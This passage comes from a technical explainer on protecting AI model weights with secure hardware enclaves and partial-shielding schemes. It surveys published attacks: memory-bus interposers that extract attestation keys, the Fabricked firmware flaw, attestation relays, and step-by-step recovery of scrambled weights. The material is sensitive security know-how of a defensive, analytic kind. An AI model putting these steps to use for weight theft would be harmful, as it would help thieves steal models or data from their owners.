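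OPAQUE also acknowledges a problem that no list of conditions can solve. The broker can check that a signature is valid, but not that the chip made it. A thief who has extracted the signing key from one genuine chip can run the loader on an ordinary computer, sign a valid attestation and receive the key to the weights.

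## How has secure hardware been defeated by those who control the server?

Someone with physical access to a server can extract the signing key from a genuine chip with less than $1,000 of equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues did this in *TEE.fail* (October 2025), taking the key from an Intel server that still had Intel's highest trust rating and using it to sign attestations for enclaves that didn't exist. Other attacks need only control of the server's software. The operator of a rented data centre has both kinds of access.

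### Recording the memory traffic

A processor has little memory of its own, so an enclave's data constantly moves between the processor and separate memory modules. The processor encrypts the data before sending it out. Chuang and colleagues recorded this traffic by putting a small device between one module and its slot. They built it with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand equipment, whereas earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

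The device records only ciphertext. But server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft*, write this as

*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*, where *m* = *T*(*a*)

Here *v* is the value, *a* is its address, *T* turns the address into a mask, *P* encrypts with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Nothing in the formula changes over time. The alternative is to include a counter that goes up with every write. With made-up ciphertexts, four writes to one address might look like this:

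| Value written | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 58 | 34 |
| 2 | 13 | 71 |
| 7 | 58 | 26 |
| 7 | 58 | 90 |

Someone without the key can see from the middle column that the first, third and fourth values are equal, but can learn nothing from the last column.

Repeated ciphertexts are enough to reveal a signing key. A signing program typically processes its key a few bits at a time, fetching one of a small set of values for each piece. These values produce only a few ciphertexts, so the attacker can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to pieces of the key. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation.

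Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the protection when it raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The increase made room for large models in an enclave, but with weaker encryption.

The attacker must also control the operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out. Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to place the enclave's data on the memory module they were watching. This requirement is an obstacle for an intruder who has only physical access, but not for the data centre's operator, who installed the operating system.

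### What the stolen keys were good for

On Intel machines, a single Intel-signed program signs all attestations, for small enclaves (SGX) and protected virtual machines (TDX) alike. With that program's key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any attestation they liked. One forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

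On AMD machines, the attackers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine, but they did not get the chip's attestation key. AMD's newest server chips have a feature that prevents the host's software from reading the ciphertexts, but it cannot stop a device attached to the memory module from reading them.

An H100's protected mode requires a processor that supports AMD's, Intel's or Arm's protected virtual machines, as Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. If the virtual machine is fake, its check of the GPU's attestation can't be trusted. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness without breaking into NVIDIA's GPU. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language model interface that passed the check without any protection.

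Two related attacks came out shortly before. WireTap, by researchers from the same universities, extracted a signing key from older Intel servers in less than 45 minutes. Battering RAM, by another team, used a device that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption. The Battering RAM device works only with older DDR4 memory, but its designers believe a more advanced device could work with DDR5, SecurityWeek reports.

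### The vendors' reply

The chip makers did not dispute these results. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD said it planned no mitigations for the same reason, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD gave the same answer to an attack like Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

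This position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data center and worries about hackers or a careless administrator. The large cloud companies have armed guards and biometric locks, so an outsider carrying the equipment for an attack would have trouble reaching a server. The position is much less reasonable for the radiology lab, because the vendors' guarantee assumes that the operator won't open the server. Chuang and colleagues tell users to make sure they trust their cloud, but the lab wanted an enclave because it doesn't trust the operator.

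The marketing makes it easy to miss that the protections exclude physical attacks. All three vendors assure customers that their products' protections hold even if an attacker has taken over the operating system, as Goodin (2025) notes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. AMD states the exclusion in a table in a technical paper.

The operator risks exposure, because several employees would have to obtain the device, install it in a live server and collect the data, and any of them might talk. That risk probably deters a public cloud company, whose business depends on customers' trust. It would deter a government-run data centre much less, and would hardly deter a customer who runs the model on its own premises, where nobody from the lab is present.

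Vendors sometimes fix attacks that they consider out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD released fixes for a physical attack other than TEE.fail while insisting that it fell outside the threat model. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the memory encryption is built into the chip. Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes a processor's low-level instructions, cannot alter this encryption. Servers already in use will stay vulnerable until someone replaces them.

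Some defenders therefore want to verify where a machine is. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs the unique identity number of each of its chips, and a customer checks that signature along with the attestation. The check takes about five milliseconds. It would stop a thief who runs a doctored server in a basement and pretends it belongs to a reputable cloud. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The radiology lab suspects the data centre itself, so proof that the server belongs to the data centre would not protect it.

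### Fabricked and other attacks through software

Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, is an attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's system for protected virtual machines. It requires no physical access, and AMD promises to stop this kind of attacker.

SEV-SNP keeps a table in main memory that records who may use each four-kilobyte page. The hardware checks this table on every memory access and blocks the host from protected pages. A small security processor on the chip fills in the table when the server starts.

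AMD's server chips consist of several pieces of silicon, and an interconnect called Infinity Fabric carries requests between them. During start-up, the motherboard's firmware sets some of the rules for routing these requests. The operator can replace this firmware, so AMD treats it as untrusted and relies on the security processor to check and lock the rules.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found two mistakes that together break the system. The firmware could leave some of the rules unlocked, and rules for devices took priority over rules for memory. Malicious firmware could therefore divert the security processor's own writes so that they never reached the table. The security processor would still report a normal startup.

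With the table in this state, the host can read and change the memory of any protected virtual machine. Schlüter and colleagues also forged attestation reports and switched on debug mode in a running virtual machine. The lab's key service would normally refuse an enclave in debug mode, but the operator can switch it on after the loader has passed the check and received the key. The attack works every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

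Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists a first firmware fix on 26 November and fixes for AMD's other main server lines in December. The attestation includes the firmware version, so the lab can refuse to release its key to an unpatched server. The lab has to enforce this itself because a dishonest operator has no reason to install the patch. AMD rated the severity 5.9 out of 10 and scored the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads protected memory.

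*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) attacks the same security processor as Fabricked, also through the interconnect, and tricks it into writing values the attacker chooses. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) attacks SEV-SNP by manipulating the pointer that a program uses to keep track of its working data. In BadAML, which the Ritual essay describes, the host supplies a routine-looking table of hardware settings that contains code, and the protected virtual machine runs that code with access to its own private memory.

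These examples mostly involve AMD, but that is weak evidence that Intel's hardware is more secure. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's equivalent checks, but gave up because Intel keeps them proprietary and undocumented.

### Leaks from running the model

A host that cannot read an enclave's memory may still learn something from how the enclave behaves. Like the later TEE.fail, HyperTheft (2024) looked for repeated ciphertexts, but it did so on AMD machines where the host's software could see them.

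Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 4, 5 and 1 by the weights 2, 0 and 3 and keeps a running total at one address. The total goes from 8 to 8 to 11. The first two ciphertexts match, so the host learns that the second product was zero. These repeats are far too sparse to reveal every weight, so Yuan and colleagues trained a separate neural network that takes the pattern of repeats from a run of the victim model and produces weights for a substitute model that performs the same task.

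The attacker needs to know only the task and the general type of input, such as chest X-rays. Watching one run is enough for a model that answers yes or no. With more possible answers, the method may need a run and a substitute for each answer, so it suits a radiology model with a dozen diagnoses much better than a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the weights themselves. Many networks use activation functions that rely on the exponential, and the standard code for the exponential takes different paths for inputs of different sizes. The host can interrupt an SGX enclave after every instruction and see which page of memory it uses, which reveals the path it took.

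For example, a unit might compute 2*x* − 6 and pass the result to the exponential function. In a simplified version of that function's code, the execution path changes when the input reaches 1 and again when it reaches 88. Without seeing the unit's output, the attacker tries different values of *x* and finds that the path changes at *x* = 3.5 and *x* = 47. The result rises by 87 between these points while *x* rises by 43.5, so the weight is 2 and the constant is −6.

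This method recovered the weights of the first layer almost exactly, but it recovered the weights of deeper layers only partly and under certain conditions. The test network had 11 inputs. At about 20 queries per weight, a model with a trillion weights would take about 20 trillion queries, even if the method worked on every layer.

Park, Kong and colleagues, in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, timed each instruction in an SGX enclave to work out the model's architecture.

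| Attack | Target | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Models in AMD's protected virtual machines | Substitute weights that do the same task with 77% to 97% accuracy |
| Spielman and colleagues | A small network in an Intel SGX enclave | All first-layer weights, with an average error below 1%; some deeper ones |
| Park and colleagues | Models in Intel SGX enclaves | The architecture, with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy; no weights |

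All three attacks target models that run on the processor, and none recovered a large language model from a protected GPU. The lab can defend against some of them in its own loader. Cryptographers already write their code to follow the same path whatever the secret is, and Spielman and colleagues recommend similar care for machine learning software. HyperTheft required the host to read ciphertexts, which AMD's newer chips prevent. But Yuan and colleagues point out that a device on the memory bus could collect the same patterns from any processor that uses deterministic encryption.

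### Genuine attestations from the wrong machine

An attacker may not need to forge an attestation if it can reuse a real one. A client connecting to a confidential service wants proof that the computer at the other end is an enclave. In one common design, the server sends its attestation during the handshake that sets up the encrypted connection. The attestation certifies a temporary key, and anyone who obtains that key can pass on the enclave's genuine attestation while the client's data goes to another machine.

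Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, using a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, and found that all seven allowed the relay. The first affected product was Cocos AI, and SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* also names Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's private processing for WhatsApp. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable in their September 2026 draft.

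They recommend sending the attestation after the handshake, when both sides share a secret unique to that connection. Privasys, another affected company, has switched to this approach. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) shows how to add a similar check without changing the application.

The relay has a severity score of 7.5, higher than Fabricked's 5.9, and Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested connections are among the weakest links in confidential computing. But the scores make the relay look more serious relative to Fabricked than it is. The relay works only if the attacker has the temporary key, as SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) explains, so some other flaw must leak that key. One possible cause is bad random numbers. Some of AMD's Zen 5 processors could return numbers that were not random enough while reporting no error.

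The published cases involve clients' data, but the lab's key service also relies on an attestation when it sends a secret to a remote machine. If the enclave's temporary private key leaks in time, the operator can decrypt the service's reply and read the model's key.

### Theft by another customer

The data centre's other customers are a separate threat. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, attacked an NVIDIA GPU from an ordinary program run by another user of it. They used Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. They flipped a bit in the tables that control which program may use which memory, which gave them access to all of the GPU's memory, including a language model's weights. They then took control of the whole host.

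The Rowhammer tests used an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction turned off. Two cloud providers offered such cards with error correction off by default. Nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the type of memory in data-centre GPUs like the H100, though NVIDIA has suggested that these GPUs may be affected too.

The lab can mostly avoid this thief by renting whole GPUs and keeping error correction on. Neither measure protects against the operator, who already controls the host and doesn't need to flip bits.

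### From a forged attestation to the weights

The data centre already stores the radiology lab's encrypted model, so the operator needs only the decryption key. With a signing key from one of its own servers, it can pass all of the key service's checks from an ordinary computer:

| What the key service checks | Why the operator passes |
|---|---|
| A genuine chip signed the attestation | The signing key came from a genuine chip |
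| The loader's hash is on the approved list | The hash is no secret, and the operator can sign any hash |
| The nonce is new | The operator signs after receiving it |
| The firmware is up to date | The server that lost its key was up to date |
| Nobody has revoked the chip's certificate | Nobody knows about the theft |
| The GPU is protected | The operator passes on another GPU's genuine attestation |

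The operator also made the temporary key pair for the forged attestation, so it can read the key service's reply and decrypt the weights.

Secret Network, a blockchain system, relies on enclaves to keep its users' data private. WireTap used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and obtain the secret seed that the network's enclaves share.

Keeping the key inside an enclave would not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network without forging anything, by reading a private key directly from one participating machine's enclave and using it to obtain the master key for the whole network. If several enclaves hold a model's key, a thief needs to break only one of them.

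The lab's log would show an ordinary start-up. The lab might become suspicious if the key service released the key more often than expected, but servers restart for many innocent reasons, and the operator could restart one as cover.

Once the lab learns of a flaw, it can demand newer firmware, revoke certificates and encrypt the model again under a new key. These steps affect only future releases of the key. Researchers told AMD about the Fabricked flaw about three months before the first fix and about eight months before the public announcement. An operator who discovered the flaw independently could have used it during that time. TEE.fail has no fixed firmware version for the lab to demand.

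Late patches still help the hospital, because they protect new scans that the operator hasn't seen. They help the lab much less, because the operator may have already copied the model's weights.

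## Is it enough to shield part of the model and scramble the rest?

Running a neural network in an enclave on an ordinary processor is slow, even if nobody can break the enclave. GPUs multiply matrices much faster, but most have no protection of their own. The H100 has protection, but it cost about $30,000 in mid-2024, more than 15 times as much as an RTX 4090 gaming card (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *TEESlice*). A hospital that runs the radiology lab's model on its own computers is more likely to have the gaming card.

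In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang and colleagues found that, on a desktop computer, three image networks ran 37 to 76 times faster on an unprotected GPU than inside an Intel enclave. Designers therefore keep a small secret in the enclave and run the heavy arithmetic on the GPU, where the machine's owner can read everything. Some put selected layers in the enclave and leave the rest readable. Others lock all the weights by scrambling them in a way that only the enclave can undo.

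A lab that rents protected GPUs has less need for partial shielding, because it can run the whole model in an enclave and usually lose only a few percent of its speed. Partial shielding is mainly for cheaper hardware, especially machines the client owns.

### Hiding a few layers

Zhang and colleagues sorted the designs published between 2018 and 2023 into five types and attacked one of each. They assumed that the enclave itself was perfect and that it returned only labels. Their thief worked like this:

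1. The thief works out the network's architecture and downloads a public model with the same one.
2. The thief overwrites the public model's weights with every weight that the GPU exposes, so the public weights remain only where the enclave hides the private ones.
3. The thief asks the protected model a limited number of questions and trains the copy on the answers.

The table gives the results for ResNet18, a standard image network, on photographs in ten categories. Random guessing would score 10%.

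| Design | What it protects | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9% |
| Soter | A random fifth of the layers; it multiplies the others by a secret number | 92.6% |
| ShadowNet | The steps between the multiplications; it scrambles the weights | 91.6% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights | 89.9% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% |
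| Whole model in the enclave | Everything | 19.9% |

The public model helps so much because the victim started from it too. Developers often fine-tune a public model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the public version of a hidden layer is a good substitute for the private one, and a few answers are enough to adjust it. Fine-tuning also changes every layer, so the layers outside the enclave contain private information whichever layers the designer shields.

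Putting more layers in the enclave helps, but the amount needed is unpredictable. To match the protection of a fully shielded model, four of the designs had to do between 82% and 95% of the arithmetic in the enclave on average. For AlexNet, the design that hides the last layers had to do 39% of the arithmetic there with one set of images and 100% with another. A lab could find the right amount only by attacking its own model, and a better attack might later make that amount insufficient.

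### Training the secret part separately

Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, separates the private part of the model from the public part before training. The lab freezes a public model and trains small add-on networks, called slices, on its private data. Each slice takes the output of one public layer, feeds a later one, and is 18 times smaller than that later layer. The lab then removes the least important slices one batch at a time, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The enclave runs the remaining slices and the steps between the multiplications. The GPU runs the public layers, whose weights anyone can download.

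Copies stolen from TEESlice were on average only 1.23 times as accurate as copies stolen from a fully shielded model, compared with 3.76 to 4.28 times for the five older designs. TEESlice did about 5% of the arithmetic in the enclave, and the two larger networks lost an average of 0.34% of their accuracy. *eNNclave*, which also relies on public layers, lost 34% in the same comparison.

On the desktop computer, TEESlice was 6 to 47 times as fast as running everything in the enclave, but still 1.4 to 12 times slower than the unprotected GPU. Li and colleagues later extended the method to language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices.

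Like *eNNclave*, TEESlice protects only what the lab adds to a public model, so it doesn't suit a lab that trained its whole model itself.

### Locking all the weights

The simplest scrambling methods shuffle the lists of numbers that make up a weight matrix and multiply each list by a secret number. Suppose a public model contains the lists (3, 4) and (5, −1), and the lab's fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4) and (5, −0.9). The lab doubles the first, triples the second and swaps them, so the GPU holds (15, −2.7) and (6.2, 8). Multiplying a list doesn't change the ratio between its numbers, so the thief can match (6.2, 8) to (3, 4) because 6.2/8 is close to 3/4.

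ArrowMatch, a 2025 attack, works this way (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*). Its inventors also proposed a stronger defense, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret list to each weight list. This changes the ratios, so the thief can no longer match the lists one by one.

But every locked list now contains some of the same secret list. Liu and colleagues applied a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to the whole matrix to find the direction the lists shared. They removed it and matched what was left to the public model. In six tests they recovered 99.92% to 100% of the secret order without querying the protected model. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

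Adding more secret lists makes the copy worse but doesn't hide the order. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 64 to 512 in one test, the copy's agreement with the original fell from 96% to 48%, but they still recovered 99.98% of the order. Each added list also gives the enclave more to store and correct.

ArrowCloak's inventors argued that breaking it was as hard as learning with errors, the problem of solving equations that contain small random errors. Much modern encryption relies on the difficulty of this problem. Proving their claim required showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. They showed only that their own equation could be rewritten to look like a learning with errors problem, and Liu and colleagues found mistakes in the rewriting as well.

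ArrowMatch and the attack by Liu and colleagues both need a public model related to the secret one, so a lab that trained its model from scratch would not be vulnerable to either.

### Mask, offload, restore

TransLinkGuard protects a language model by shuffling its weights and keeping the secret order in the enclave. In most of each layer, the shuffles of the weights and the activations cancel out, so the GPU can compute without the enclave. Before the last matrix in each layer, the enclave has to put the activations into the right secret order. It also adds random noise, because otherwise the owner of the GPU could work out the order by comparing the activations before and after.

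In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) call this pattern "mask, offload, restore" and find it in several systems. The small layer from the earlier examples has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and its input is (4, 5). The lab has swapped the columns, so the GPU holds the rows (1, 2) and (3, 0).

1. Mask: the enclave picks the noise *m* = (20, 7) and adds it to the input, which gives (24, 12). It swaps the two numbers and sends (12, 24) to the GPU.
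2. Offload: the GPU multiplies by the locked weights and returns 1 × 12 + 2 × 24 = 60 and 3 × 12 + 0 × 24 = 36.
3. Restore: the enclave subtracts *Wm*, which is (47, 21), and gets (13, 15).

Without the noise, the GPU would have received (5, 4), and anyone who had seen (4, 5) go into the enclave would know the numbers had been swapped. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so adding fresh noise each time makes the masked numbers look completely random.

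The third step is slow. To find (47, 21), the enclave has to multiply *W* by *m*, which is as large a multiplication as the one it sent to the GPU to avoid doing. For LLaMA-3 8B, the matrix takes up 224 megabytes in the required format, and the multiplication takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token over 32 layers. In Saini and colleagues' tests on an Intel enclave, producing the first token from a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds.

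It is much faster to store a few noise lists and their products with *W* at start-up and mix them in random proportions for each query, as Talaria also does. With ten lists, this needs only 0.7 megabytes per layer, and the first token arrived in 3.61 seconds.

### Breaking reused noise

This shortcut has the same weakness as Talaria's masks, which vary in only a few directions. With ten stored lists, the noise in LLaMA-3 8B covers ten of 14,336 possible directions.

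Suppose a layer has three inputs, and the enclave stores a single noise list, (1, 2, 4), which it multiplies by a new random number each time. Its secret shuffle moves the first number to the end, so the GPU sees multiples of (2, 4, 1). A thief who controls the GPU also controls what goes into the enclave and can proceed like this:

1. The thief enters (0, 0, 0). The enclave sends out (6, 12, 3), which is pure noise, so the thief knows that all noise is a multiple of (2, 4, 1).
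2. The thief enters (1, 0, 0) and sees (10, 20, 6). Subtracting 5 × (2, 4, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1), so the first number moves to third place. No other multiple leaves a single 1 and two zeros.
3. The thief does the same with the other positions, which reveals the whole shuffle, and then unlocks the weights.

With ten stored lists, the first step takes about a dozen queries instead of one, and the second takes one query per input. Saini and colleagues needed about 14,350 queries and 6.2 minutes to recover a shuffle in one layer of LLaMA-3 8B. At that rate, all 32 layers would take just over three hours. One layer of a model with 405 billion weights took 101 minutes with a single-threaded program.

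The stolen model scored 82.34% on a set of maths problems, the same as the original. It also generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the enclave.

This attack doesn't need a related public model, so it threatens labs that train from scratch. It also works against a perfect enclave, so the attacker doesn't need any of the hardware attacks in the last section. Saini and colleagues tested it on their own simulation of TransLinkGuard's protocol with stored noise. A system that never reused its noise would resist it.

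Storing more lists only delays the thief, because the attack's running time grows in proportion to the number of lists. An enclave with 128 megabytes has room for at most 56 lists per layer of LLaMA-3 8B. Mixing a random selection of the lists each time doesn't help either, since the thief just needs more samples.

Soter has the same weakness in its integrity checks. To catch a GPU that returns wrong results, it hides test inputs with known answers among the real data, but it makes all of these inputs from ten stored tests. Saini and colleagues could tell them apart from the real data, so a malicious GPU could return correct results for the tests and tamper with everything else.

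The obvious fix is to prepare fresh lists of noise in advance and use each one once, as with Beaver triples. For LLaMA-3 8B, one noise list and its product take about 74 kilobytes, or 2.4 megabytes per token over 32 layers, so a thousand-token answer would use 2.4 gigabytes. Each list must also be multiplied by *W* on a machine that the lab trusts, so for these matrices that machine would do as much work in advance as the GPU does later. Fresh noise makes sense if the lab has spare computing power at quiet times, but it doesn't reduce the total trusted computing for these matrices.

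### SLIP and its assumption

Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, split each important weight matrix between a trusted machine and an untrusted one. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple grids and ranks them by how much they contribute. For example, the matrix with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6) is the sum of two grids:

- a large one with rows (5, 5) and (5, 5), which the trusted machine keeps
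- a small one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which goes to the untrusted machine

For the input (4, 5), the trusted machine adds the two numbers and multiplies by 5, which gives 45 for both rows. The untrusted machine gets −1 and 1, so the totals are 44 and 46, the same as with the full matrix. In a large matrix, the trusted machine does much less work because it keeps only a few grids. It has to keep at least two, because Refael and colleagues found that a thief could solve for a single one. It also masks the activations with random noise before sending them out, much as in TransLinkGuard.

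Refael and colleagues proved that the masked messages are perfectly random, so the untrusted machine learns nothing from them. *SLIP-SEC*, the later paper with the integrity check described above, gives proofs both for a machine that follows the protocol and for one that cheats. The proofs require the trusted machine to prepare fresh noise in advance for every query.

Both papers also assume that the split is "safe", meaning that a thief who has the exposed weights and can query the model does no better than one who can only query it. Nobody has proved this for a language model, and Refael and colleagues call it a hypothesis.

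In their experiments, removing fewer than ten grids from one layer could raise a model's perplexity from around 10 to several thousand. They then tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by fine-tuning it on public data, but this failed for splits that gave the untrusted machine between 92% and 97.5% of the work. These results are encouraging, but the five designs that Zhang and colleagues broke had also looked safe in their designers' tests. The Phi-2 experiment also didn't test whether a thief could replace the missing grids with the largest ones from a related public model.

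The 2024 version also seems to have a gap, judging by the algorithm as written. The algorithm splits only some layers, and the trusted machine sends its result back unmasked whenever the next layer is not split. If a split layer sits between two unsplit ones, the untrusted machine sees the split layer's input and output. It can then solve for the hidden weights with the equations that Refael and colleagues themselves warn about. Splitting every layer, as the protocol in *SLIP-SEC* does, closes this gap.

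SLIP's speed is also uncertain. Refael and colleagues simulated a simplified model without attention layers and estimated a total time of about 222 milliseconds, including 71 milliseconds to send data between the machines. The trusted machine did 1.5% of the operations, not counting the work of preparing the noise.

### MirageNet and Amulet

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects image networks built from kernels, which are small grids of weights. The lab mixes some random kernels in secret proportions and subtracts the mixture from each real kernel. The GPU receives the altered kernels, the random ones and some decoys in shuffled order and runs them all. The enclave knows the proportions and the order, so it can add the mixture's contribution back to the results and ignore the decoys.

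Zheng and colleagues report that model stealing falls to the level of random guessing. Their case for security is statistical: real and decoy kernels have similar averages and spreads, and the altered kernels no longer resemble those of a public model. The speed claim is harder to assess, because the 16% reduction in overhead given in the abstract is followed by a drafting note to replace it with the concrete value.

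The algorithm as written also has a weakness like ArrowCloak's, because it subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer. If two real weights are 7 and 9 and the mixture is 5, the GPU receives 2 and 4, which still differ by 2. A thief who compared these differences with a public model's would then only have to undo the shuffling. The algorithm also precomputes the effect of one noise pattern, which looks like the reuse that Saini and colleagues exploited. Nobody appears to have tried either attack on MirageNet.

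*Amulet* (2025) describes a different way to scramble the weights and proves that the scrambled weights reveal no information about the originals. The GPU exchanges data with the enclave only twice per query, before and after inference. Inference takes up to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU. A proof of this kind is much stronger than a test against known attacks, provided that it also covers what the thief sees while the model is running, because attackers broke TransLinkGuard using stolen activations.

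### Shuffling the memory instead of the weights

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) scrambles where the weights sit in the GPU's memory, without using an enclave or changing the weights themselves. Inference software usually stores a model in long, continuous stretches, in layer order, so a thief who copies the raw memory can easily put the model back together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their two-megabyte pages across the memory. It also fills the connection between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

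In Jain and colleagues' tests, the defence cut the share of memory laid out continuously from over 90% to below 3%. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours without the defence, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. Normal inference was not measurably slower, although loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte.

These results depend on how the thief puts the pages back in order. Jain and colleagues' thief tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. A thief with a related public model might instead match each page to the public weights, as ArrowMatch does with lists. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, but that is still short, because the thief has to succeed only once.

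Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They assume an attacker outside the serving machine, such as another customer's virtual machine, another GPU on the same network, or someone tapping the hardware. They trust the operating system, the drivers and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines). In a rented data centre, the hypervisor normally belongs to the operator. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can read the map from virtual to physical memory can defeat any defence of this type.
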